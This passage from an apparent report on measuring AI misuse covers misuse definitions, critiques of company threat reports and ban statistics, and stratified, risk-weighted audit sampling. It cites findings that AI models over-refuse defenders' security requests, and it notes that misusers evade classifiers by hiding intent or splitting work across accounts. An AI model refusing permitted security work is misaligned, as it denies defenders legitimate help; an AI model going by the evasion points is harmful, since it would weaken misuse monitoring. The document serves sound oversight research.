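A measure of likely harm would be easier to compare, but reviewers would need a scale for it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how AI models handle security requests, divides each of its 430 tasks into three steps. The model explains a software flaw, writes a "proof of concept" that shows the flaw is real, and then writes an exploit that an attacker could use. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, the proof of concept only makes the program crash. Reviewers could grade real conversations in a similar way, although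 *CyberDualEval* notes that public code collections use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

### When the text does not show intent

A security engineer and an attacker can make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a developer who wants to fix the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. Similarly, in biology, a question about how a virus evades immunity could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack.

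The rules often depend on facts outside the conversation. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy covers "dual-use" activity, which can serve attack or defence, when the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. A reviewer applying that rule has to know what the user plans to do and who owns the system. The conversation may not include this information, and the user may lie about it.

AI models also have trouble with the distinction. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) looked at security requests from defenders that models had refused. A predictor using the meaning of the prompts scored 0.827 at telling which ones a model would refuse, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one using keywords scored 0.572. The models seem to refuse requests that are close in meaning to an attack, and defenders have to discuss attacks to do their work. An AI labeller that did the same would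 count many of those defenders as attackers.

Whether a conversation counts as misuse can depend on what the user intended, whereas an infection exists regardless of intent and a good enough test can find it. Two users can send identical messages when only one of them is committing misuse, and no reviewer, however skilled, could tell which from the text alone. Experts may disagree even about conversations that contain more evidence.

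Counting only users who announce a harmful plan would miss too many cases. OpenAI keeps its criteria for referring threats to the police flexible because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that a single output is often hard to judge as propaganda without knowing how people distribute it and whom it affects.

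A practical approach is to define misuse by the evidence available to the reviewer and to report unclear cases separately. Suppose reviewers on the example platform find good evidence of misuse in 10,000 of the month's 100 million conversations, and another 5,000 could be either misuse or legitimate work. Prevalence is then 0.01% by this definition, or 0.015% if every unclear case is misuse. Even the higher figure leaves out conversations that looked innocent because users hid their purpose well.

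Extra information can shrink the unclear group. Providers sometimes verify users' identities and approve organisations for security work, which gives a reviewer some evidence about authorisation. This evidence doesn't prove a particular request was legitimate, since an approved user can still go beyond what a system's owner has allowed.

### Writing the question out in full

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that makes many of these choices explicit, modelled on one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. They call it SORT, after its four parts: subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst fills in the blanks of one question: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

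Here is how it could work for bank-impersonation fraud on the example platform.

| Part | What the analyst specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is in the population | Conversations on the platform |
| Opportunity | What makes the event possible | The user asks for a message to send to someone else |
| Risk event | What to count | The user asks for a message that poses as a bank to obtain money or passwords |
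| Timeframe | The period | One calendar month |

The misuse rate depends heavily on which conversations count as opportunities for misuse. Suppose there are 100 million conversations in a month, 5 million in which users ask for a message to someone else, and 2,000 such fraud requests. Fraud requests then make up 0.04% of the conversations asking for a message but only 0.002% of all conversations. The first rate measures how often people abuse this particular use of the system, while the second is better for planning an audit of all traffic.

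A precise question may still have no answer. One question Mengesha and colleagues tried was how many of the large financial organisations that attackers target with the help of AI suffer data breaches each year. They found no source that separated breaches by AI involvement. Recorded breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between two consecutive years, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They thought the fall was probably noise from changes in who supplied the data.

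The question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that the analyst may need to loosen it if many records match some of its parts but few match all of them. The template doesn't include a rule for judging intent, so the analyst has to write one separately.

The population has to be defined as carefully as the event. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which is about ordinary use, covers four consumer plans and excludes the coding product Codex and the business and education products. A misuse rate for consumer plans alone could differ greatly from one that included Codex, where security work is presumably more common.

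### A definition for the example platform

For the example platform, the question is: among all conversations with at least one user message in a calendar month, how many contain an attempt at misuse that month? The population includes every product and plan on the platform. Reviewers follow these rules:

- A conversation counts if the user asks for help that the usage policy prohibits, whether or not the model gives it. Reviewers apply the version of the policy in force on the first day of the month.
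- Each conversation counts once, however many violating messages it contains. If it continues into another month, only the messages from the month in question can make it a case.
- Reviewers read the whole conversation up to the end of the month, along with any information the provider has about the account's authorisation for security or biology work. They do not search the user's other conversations.
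- Where the policy depends on purpose or authorisation, a case needs specific evidence of a prohibited purpose or missing authorisation. A suspicious topic is not enough. Where the policy bans something whatever the purpose, such as sexual material involving children, the request itself is enough.
- If the evidence could support either reading, reviewers mark the conversation "unclear". It stays out of the main count, and the provider publishes the number of unclear conversations next to it.
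- For each case, reviewers also record the type of misuse, how serious the likely harm is, and whether the model refused, partly helped or fully helped.

The 10,000 cases on the example platform are conversations that meet this definition. The account with 200 messages would add two cases and 18 other conversations to the month's total. If its owner had spread one harmful project over several accounts so that each conversation looked harmless, the project would add no cases.

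## What published misuse figures can and cannot tell you

Most of what AI companies publish about misuse describes cases they caught. Companies keep changing how they look for misuse, so a trend in those cases may come from a change in users, detection methods, or both.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised what each account had done and matched it against MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of cyberattack techniques. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already broken into.

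The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which sums points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If each half contributed 416 accounts, the margin of error on that 22.6-point increase would be about 7 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

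Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also point to changes in what people asked Claude to do. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. More of the activity therefore came from people who already seemed to be inside someone's network. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the same work, concludes that attackers are using AI in ways that make them more dangerous, but describes the evidence more cautiously as "consistent with" AI helping to raise the threat from attackers.

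The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse that year, chosen because the researchers knew enough about them to identify the techniques. To appear in the study, an account had to attract Anthropic's attention, get banned and leave a detailed enough record. A dangerous account may be more likely than a minor one to meet each condition, if only because investigators spend longer on it.

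### How detection alone could produce the rise

Call an account "higher-risk" if it scores as medium risk or above. Suppose there are H higher-risk misusers and L others, and that their chances of ending up in the study are p and q. The study will then contain about H × p higher-risk accounts and L × q others, so

odds in the study = (H × p) / (L × q) = (H / L) × (p / q)

The odds that a studied account is higher-risk equal the odds among all misusers, multiplied by how many times more likely a higher-risk account is to be included than a lower-risk one.

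The published share of higher-risk accounts was 33.5% in the first half of the year, which gives odds of 33.5 to 66.5, or 0.504. In the second half it was 56.1%, which gives odds of 1.278. If 20% of all cyber misusers were higher-risk throughout the year, the odds among all misusers would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. To produce the published figures, higher-risk accounts would then have to be 0.504 / 0.25 = 2.0 times as likely as others to enter the study in the first half, and 1.278 / 0.25 = 5.1 times as likely in the second.

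The higher-risk share of the studied accounts could rise from 33% to 56% without any change in the users. For example, each half might have 10,000 misusers, 2,000 of them higher-risk. If the study includes 4% of the higher-risk accounts and 2% of the others in the first half, it has 80 higher-risk accounts and 160 others, so 33% are higher-risk. If it includes 10.2% of the higher-risk accounts and still 2% of the others in the second half, it has 204 higher-risk accounts and 160 others, so 56% are higher-risk.

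The 20% is invented, and other combinations fit the published figures just as well.

| Higher-risk share of all misusers, first half | Second half | Relative chance of inclusion, first half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 30% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 39% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 15% | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| 33.5% | 56.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the fourth row, the higher-risk share of all misusers falls while the share in the study rises.

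Whatever the true starting share, detection can explain the whole rise only if the relative chance of inclusion grew by a factor of about 2.5 (1.278 / 0.504) between the two halves. That is a large change for half a year, but several smaller changes could have combined to produce it. For example, the ratio would be 5.1 if higher-risk accounts were 2.3 times as likely to be banned and, once banned, 2.2 times as likely to have a detailed enough record. The ratio would also rise if Anthropic caught fewer minor cases.

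The scoring could have contributed too. Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so that an account still gets a meaningful score when one part is unclear. An investigator who finds evidence of a victim can therefore raise an account's score even if its owner did nothing different. However, the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, and it would probably have risen if investigators had just begun to keep fuller records. Some real change in the users therefore seems likely, but we can't tell from the published data how much of the 22.6 points it explains.

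The shift towards account discovery and data theft doesn't settle the question either, because those percentages describe the same selected accounts. If detection tools improved at detecting activity inside a network, they would have flagged more of these cases.

The same caution applies to figures that don't involve a trend. Guru and colleagues report that 80% of the actors in their study misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If cyber misusers on Claude Code were four times as likely as other cyber misusers to enter the study, perhaps because an agent's commands leave a clearer record, only half of all cyber misusers would have used it. Even if the true figure were 80%, it would not show that Claude Code users are especially likely to be criminals, because that also depends on how many people use it for ordinary work.

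Correlations among banned accounts can also differ from those among all misusers. Among the banned accounts, technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. If Anthropic notices unskilled users mainly when they do something dangerous, and misses skilled users who hide their dangerous work, this correlation will be weaker than it is among all misusers.

### What would separate better detection from a real change

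Anthropic could run its second-half tools on the first-half logs, if it still has those logs. If better tools explain the whole rise, about 56% of the accounts they find in the older logs should be higher-risk too. If the users changed but the tools' tendency to pick out higher-risk accounts did not, the share should stay near 33.5%. Investigators would have to select and score both sets of accounts by the same rules, ideally without knowing which half an account came from.

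Knowing how Anthropic found each account would also help. Some leads come from outside the company, and updating its classifiers doesn't affect those. If the higher-risk share rose just as much among accounts found through outside leads, better classifiers would be a poor explanation for the rise. This would be useful evidence but not proof, because outside partners may also have changed what they look for.

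Publishing the number of banned accounts at each risk level, and the number left out for lack of detail, would show which group grew. Guru and colleagues say that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is increasing, but neither a rising percentage nor a rising number of caught accounts can establish that. In the example with 10,000 misusers, the number of accounts in the study rose from 240 to 364 while the number of misusers stayed the same.

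The most direct evidence would come from a random sample of all accounts in each half, scored by the same rules. This would estimate the mix of misusers without relying on the detection tools, but the samples would need to be very large to include enough misusers.

Anthropic has used the study to update its classifiers so that they detect the highest-risk actors. If the update works, the higher-risk share of caught accounts should rise again in future figures, even if the users stay the same.

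### Why so few cases involved the newest models

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation (secretly using a model's answers to train a rival model), involved the newer Fable or Mythos-class models.

Anthropic says that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. These may well have kept attackers away, but there are other possible reasons. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic studying its most capable model before releasing it to the wider public, so fewer people could have misused it. Investigations take time, and recent misuse may not have come to light by August. Criminals may have found the older models good enough, or expected closer monitoring on the new ones. Anthropic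 may also have missed some misuse. And the report presents the most notable and novel cases, not a complete list.

To judge how surprising the result is, a reader needs to know each model's share of traffic. Suppose a report describes 50 independent cases, and misuse is equally common and equally easy to detect on every model. If the newest models handled 2% of conversations, one case would be expected, so finding one is no evidence for the safeguards. If they handled 20%, ten cases would be expected, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 1 in 5,000. Finding only one would then mean that something had reduced either misuse or its detection on those models.

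A "case" in such a report can also be almost any size. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of relaying almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. This would add one to a count of campaigns but thousands to a count of accounts. The report also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic did not say that the scientists intended harm, so some of these cases might be "unclear" under the example platform's definition and stay out of the main count.

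### Case studies from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's threat reports are mostly about individual operations. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one influence campaign from Russia and one from Iran. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. The equal counts don't show that influence operations held steady. Calculating how common they are, or what share OpenAI catches, requires the number of operations that used ChatGPT, including undiscovered ones.

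Investigators find these cases by following leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a much larger operation that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. If the team had started with a different lead, it might have spent those weeks uncovering something else.

The totals have the same problem. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That is about two a month. If OpenAI doubled its team of investigators or decided to publish smaller cases, that rate could double without any increase in misuse.

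Percentages of published cases are even weaker evidence. In OpenAI's June 2025 report, four of the 10 cases probably had a Chinese origin. Even if those 10 had been a random sample of all such operations, the 95% interval for the Chinese share would run from 12% to 74%. The sample was not random, so the share also depends on where investigators looked and how well each country's operators hid.

A single company often sees only part of an operation. In the Russian campaign from the October 2026 report, operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own research rather than AI text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*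 (2026) adds that attackers sometimes use different companies' AI models at different stages of their work. Adding up the cases from several companies could therefore count one campaign twice and would still miss campaigns that nobody noticed.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of its Gemini models and of other companies' tools. It describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work with little supervision. The headline of Google's shorter notice, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), is more sweeping. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that autonomous attacks happen, and defenders can learn from them how the attacks work. Calculating the share of attacks that are autonomous requires the total number of attacks, with and without AI, which Google could not get from its own logs, however carefully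 it searched them.

### Bans and appeals

Ban totals are much larger and look more like statistics. Anthropic publishes them every six months, along with the number of appeals and reversals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
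| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Bans fell by 37%, doubled, and then rose almost eightfold to 11.4 million in early 2026. Misuse probably did not follow the same path. To turn these totals into a share of accounts, a reader would need the number of active accounts in each period and the number of bans for each type of violation. Even then, the reader would know only the share of accounts that Anthropic banned, not the share that misused Claude.

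The same pages give another figure, which rose about eightfold when the search changed. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first period, Anthropic describes using hash-matching, which finds only known material. For the second, it describes also using classifiers, which can find new material. The classifiers may explain much of the increase, but we can't tell how much from the two totals alone.

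Appeal figures can't give the error rate for all bans, because they cover only the bans that people appealed. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed about 1,700 of its 1.45 million bans, or 0.12%, but more than 96% of the bans drew no appeal. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 47,000 bans in total would have been mistakes.

That larger figure may be too high, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. It could also be too low, because someone with a free account may find it easier to open a new one than to appeal, and reviewers can wrongly reject appeals. Some reversals also concern bans from an earlier period. Reviewing a few thousand randomly chosen bans again would give a much better estimate of how many were mistaken. Like the appeals, it would give no information about accounts that Anthropic should have banned but didn't.

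### Figures that start from a sample of conversations

A few publications use conversations that were not selected for looking suspicious. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic study done with Anthropic, analysed 249,834 conversations drawn at random from Claude's consumer plans. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of the conversations for breaking its usage policies.

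This figure has a denominator, but "fewer than 5%" is only an upper limit on what Anthropic removed. On the example platform, 5% would be 5 million conversations a month, 500 times the actual number of misuse cases. The figure also includes any conversations Anthropic removed by mistake and leaves out any misuse it overlooked.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Clio to come closer to measuring what a flagging system misses. Clio is an Anthropic tool that has an AI model summarise conversations and then groups similar ones into clusters. Even in 2024, running it on 100,000 conversations cost only about $49.

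In one experiment, the researchers took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, flagged or not, and had a Claude model give each one a "concern score" from 1 to 5, which they treated as the truth. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, where 1 would mean the two measures rose and fell together perfectly.

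The clusters where the two disagreed were the most useful. The classifiers had wrongly flagged combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters and advice on job applications, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They had flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

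The 60% and 31% are shares of all conversations in a cluster, some of which may have broken no rule. They are not detection rates, because a detection rate is the share of misuse that the classifiers flag. Suppose the role-play cluster held 1,000 conversations and the classifiers flagged 310. The detection rate could be almost anything, because we don't know how many of the 1,000 were misuse or how many of those were among the 310.

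| Misuse in the cluster | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 310 | 0 | 31% |
| 500 | 250 | 60 | 50% |
| 500 | 50 | 260 | 10% |
| 310 | 310 | 0 | 100% |

The correlation doesn't measure the detection rate either. If the classifiers had flagged only a tenth as many conversations in every cluster, they would have caught far less misuse, but the correlation would still be 0.71. Comparing averages can also hide disagreement within a cluster, because the model and the classifiers might each pick out 10% of the conversations but have none in common.

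Tamkin and colleagues could have got closer to a detection rate with the same data by calculating what share of all the conversations the model scored 4 or 5 had been flagged by the classifiers. That share would have been a detection rate if the model's scores were right, though any misuse that both the model and the classifiers missed would have made it too high.

The experiment also left out business customers and some of Anthropic's other classifiers, and a conversation that wasn't flagged may still have ended in a refusal. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding something rare, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

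All of these figures come from a company studying its own users. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a project led by researchers at Stanford and MIT that tries to avoid relying on such studies. The researchers combined 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, covering about 5,000 people and 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

If a company shared its misuse filter, outside researchers could run it on a collection like this and see both what it removed and what it left in, which they can rarely do with a company's own data. The share removed would not be the share of misuse, because a filter can remove harmless conversations and miss harmful ones. To estimate misuse, someone would have to read random samples of both the removed and the remaining conversations.

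The Observatory's conversations also come from people who agreed to let researchers collect them. Someone planning a fraud is unlikely to agree, which would make misuse look rarer than it is. But datasets like these can attract people who want to see what a model will do. Tamkin and colleagues found that one public collection, LMSYS-1M-Chat, had more conversations testing models' limits than the others they examined. If misuse were as rare as on the example platform, the Observatory's 24,521 conversations would contain only two or three cases.

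## Drawing a random audit sample large enough to find rare misuse

Reviewers reading random conversations on the example platform would find about one case of misuse in every 10,000, so a useful audit needs either a very large sample or a more efficient sampling method.

Suppose for now that reviewers label every conversation correctly. (Real reviewers make mistakes, and when misuse is this rare even a few can distort the estimate.)

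### Plain random sampling

The auditor first finalizes the list of the month's conversations and records which were flagged, so that the reviewers' later work can't change either. A computer then gives each conversation a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the 10,000 with the lowest numbers, so every conversation has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked.

About 37% of samples this size would contain no misuse at all. That doesn't mean the platform has none, but it does limit how much there could be. If a share p of conversations is misuse, the chance that n random ones include no misuse is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

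upper limit = 3 / n

If a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains no misuse, the upper limit on the misuse rate is 0.03%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. With 100 million conversations a month, that is 30,000 cases. If the rate were higher, a sample of that size would have less than a 5% chance of containing no misuse.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The figure of 30,000 could mislead in the same way, since it is three times the true number of cases. It is an upper limit, not an estimate, and a provider could lower it just by reviewing more conversations.

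Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes limits like this for its rarest violations. *Prevalence* explains that the company reviews random samples of content views and, for some violations, finds too few to estimate more than an upper limit. Its example is 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. Meta also cautions that small changes in such a limit may not reflect any real change. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 10,000 views gives a limit of 0.03%, and finding none in 7,500 gives 0.04%, so the limit can rise just because the sample is smaller.

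A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 10 cases. If reviewers find exactly 10, the estimated prevalence is 0.01%, with a 95% interval from about 0.005% to 0.018%, or from 4,800 to 18,400 cases. If the true prevalence were at the lower end, reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of finding 10 or more cases, and if it were at the upper end, they would have a 2.5% chance of finding 10 or fewer.

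For a margin of plus or minus 20%, reviewers need to find about 100 cases, according to Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube measures videos that break its rules. The exact figure comes from

n ≈ (1.96 / 0.2)² / p = 96 / p

where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. At a prevalence of 0.01%, n is about 960,000. The other sample sizes below come from Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*.

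| Prevalence | Reviews needed for ±20% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |
| 0.01% | about 960,000 |

Halving the margin to 10% would take four times as many reviews. The size of the platform hardly matters, because the margin depends mainly on the number of cases that reviewers find. A platform with a tenth of the traffic and the same prevalence would need almost as large a sample.

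If each review takes two minutes, 960,000 reviews take 32,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. AI labellers are much faster. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image-sharing site Pinterest uses one to label over a million items a day. Meta has started to use AI for the same purpose and says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports will reflect the change. A provider that completely trusted its AI labeller could skip sampling and label everything. Sampling still matters wherever people have to make or check the judgements, so it is worth getting more information from each review.

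### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately

A plain random sample of 100,000 conversations would include only about 50 flagged ones, although flagged conversations contain most of the misuse. The auditor can do better by dividing the traffic into parts, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The simplest strata are flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 flagged conversations and 100,000 unflagged ones, and find as much misuse as we would expect on average.

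| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the month | 50,000 | 99,950,000 |
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Misuse found | 240 | 4 |
| Conversations that each review stands for | 25 | about 1,000 |
| Estimated misuse | 6,000 | about 4,000 |
| 95% interval | 5,300 to 6,700 | 1,100 to 10,200 |

The estimated detection rate is 6,000 / (6,000 + 4,000), or 60%. The rate would be 37% with 10,200 missed cases and 85% with 1,100, so the auditor still has a wide range after 102,000 reviews.

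Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations. Finding one more case among the flagged conversations would have raised the estimate by 25, compared with 1,000 for one more among the unflagged ones, where reviewers could easily have found three or five cases instead of four by chance. Reading all 50,000 flagged conversations would replace the estimate of 6,000 with an exact count, but would still leave a range of 37% to 85%.

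To estimate total misuse as precisely as possible from a fixed number of reviews, each stratum should get a share proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a stratum with prevalence p. The standard deviation is about 50 times as large among flagged conversations, but there are 2,000 times as many unflagged ones. The flagged stratum should therefore get about 2,600 of the 102,000 reviews, so the split in the table is close to ideal. Reading every flagged conversation and using the remaining 52,000 reviews on unflagged ones would make the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) about 36% larger.

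*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also shows how a poor split can increase error. It estimates how often an AI model answered test questions correctly by checking 200 answers, grouped by how confident the model was. Checking equally many answers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while checking in proportion to group size gave 2.46 and the theoretically best split gave 2.41. On the example platform, however, proportional sampling would give the flagged stratum 51 reviews and produce almost as large an error as a plain random sample.

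The auditor doesn't know the prevalence in each stratum beforehand, so can't calculate the best split exactly. Wei and colleagues suggest taking a small pilot sample from each stratum to estimate its prevalence roughly. They add one imaginary violation and one imaginary innocent item to each pilot, so that a stratum where reviewers found no violations still gets some reviews.

### Why small audits make detection look better

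Suppose the provider reviews only 10,000 unflagged conversations. There is a 67% chance that the sample contains no misuse, and the estimated detection rate is then 100%. If reviewers find one case, it represents about 10,000 cases among all unflagged conversations, and the estimate drops to 38%. Over many such audits, the estimates would average about 78%, although the true rate is 60%.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found the same bias in searches for legal documents. In one example, a search had found a quarter of the relevant documents, but estimates based on samples of 100 documents from each stratum averaged 31%. Webber warns that this gives people who evaluate their own work an incentive to take smaller samples, which are less likely to turn up something they missed.

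Publishing the interval removes much of that incentive. A provider that finds no misuse in 10,000 unflagged conversations could still have missed about 30,000 cases, and its detection rate could be as low as 17%. To report a detection rate of 60% plus or minus 10 percentage points, it would need to review about 600,000 unflagged conversations along with its 2,000 flagged ones.

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work with so few cases. For the four missed cases in the table, it gives a range of 80 to 7,900, which is too low at both ends. In one evaluation that Webber re-examined, this method put the upper limit for the share of documents found at 107%. In simulations of legal searches, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time. Webber prefers to work out which totals are plausible for each stratum, given the sample, and then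 simulate many pairs of totals to see how much the detection rate varies. Intervals calculated this way contained the true value 95% of the time.

Wei and colleagues tried a stratified audit on six Reddit communities. From each, they took 400 comments that moderators had left up and labelled the personal attacks. In r/legaladvice, six of the 400 (1.5%) were attacks. Moderators there had removed 7.65% of all comments. If every removed comment was an attack, they had caught about 84% of attacks. The true share is probably lower, because they also remove comments for being off topic.

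The interval they report for that 1.5%, from 1.25% to 1.75%, looks much too narrow. By their own calculation, getting within 20% of the true figure would take about 5,000 labels. A simple random sample of 400 with six attacks gives an interval of 0.55% to 3.2%, and their stratified sampling should narrow that only modestly. The wider interval means moderators might have caught anywhere from 70% to 93% of attacks, even before allowing for mistaken removals. Attacks were also several hundred times as common among those comments as missed misuse is among the example platform's unflagged conversations.

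Auditors should report the detection rate rather than accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that are correct. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but a system can be accurate and still miss most of what it should catch. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments. On the example platform, the flagging system is 99.95% accurate, which is less than the 99.99% a system would score by flagging nothing.

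### Weighting the sample by a risk score

Some of the 99.95 million unflagged conversations are more likely to be misuse than others. If a model gives each one a risk score, the auditor can sample high-scoring conversations more heavily. The score only affects which conversations reviewers read, and the reviewers still decide which of them are misuse.

Without such weighting, reviewers spend most of their time on content that is almost certainly harmless. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, describe a Pinterest sample in which about 80% of items fell in the lowest tenth of the score range. After they weighted by score, every tenth of the range had at least 7% of the sample. (They altered some of their published figures for confidentiality, so these are best read as an illustration.)

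A weighted sample overrepresents misuse, so the auditor has to correct for that, and the standard way is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. Suppose, for example, that the top-scored 1% of unflagged conversations, about a million, contain 3,000 of the 4,000 missed cases, and the other 99 million contain the remaining 1,000.

1. Give each conversation a weight. Here, conversations in the top 1% get a weight of 99 and the rest get a weight of 1. The weights add up to about 198 million.
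2. Make 100,000 random draws, in which each conversation's chance of selection is its weight divided by 198 million. About half of the draws come from the top 1%.
3. Review each selected conversation and record y = 1 for misuse and y = 0 otherwise.
4. Divide each y by that conversation's chance of selection on a single draw, p, and average the results over all m draws:

missed misuse = (1/m) × Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ)

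Each case that reviewers find in the top 1% adds 20 to the estimate, and each case from the rest adds about 1,980, because conversations there were 99 times less likely to be selected. If reviewers find 150 cases in the top 1% and one elsewhere, the estimate is 150 × 20 + 1,980, or about 5,000. If they find none elsewhere, it is 3,000. A single estimate can be too high or too low, but over many audits the estimates would average 4,000. Without this weighting, 150 cases in 100,000 reviews would give an estimate of 150,000 missed cases.

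The formula is for sampling in which the same conversation can be drawn twice. Dobi and colleagues often sample without repeats instead, and report that the two methods give similar estimates in a large population. To do this, they draw a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculate −log(U)/weight, and keep the items with the smallest results. A computer can do this in a single pass through the usage log.

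### How Pinterest does it

Dobi and colleagues describe a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. It measures the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item's weight is

weight = viewsᵛ × (scoreᵍ + ε)

The exponents v and g control how strongly the sample favours widely viewed and high-scoring items. The small number ε gives even a viewed item with a score of zero some chance of selection. An item with no score yet gets a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content doesn't drop out of the sample.

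In three of Pinterest's policy areas, violations were 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as common in samples weighted by score as in samples weighted by views alone. The typical daily samples in those areas were 50,000, 100,000 and 10,000 items. Pinterest can reliably detect a week-to-week change of at least 5% to 6.5% of the area's average.

An AI provider could copy the design but probably couldn't match that precision. By Pinterest's planning formula, detecting a 5% change with 10,000 items a day requires the equivalent of about 900 violations in each day's sample. Even if weighting made violations 10.8 times as common in the sample, violations would have to make up about 0.8% of views. That percentage is a rough inference, since Pinterest keeps the real figures confidential, but it is about 80 times the prevalence of misuse on the example platform.

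YouTube's gains were smaller. Liu reports that weighting more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the interval by over 30%. Tripling the number of violations would have narrowed the interval by about 42% if every violation had counted equally.

### When stronger weighting makes the estimate worse

Finding more cases doesn't always give a better estimate. In the example above, a weight of 99 is already too high. The table compares different weights for the same 100,000 unflagged reviews.

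| Weight of the top 1% | Reviews in the top 1% | Reviews in the rest | Cases expected | Standard error of missed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 1,000 | 99,000 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 17 | 14,700 | 85,300 | 45 | 1,170 |
| 99 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 151 | 1,430 |
| 1,000 | 91,000 | 9,000 | 273 | 3,320 |

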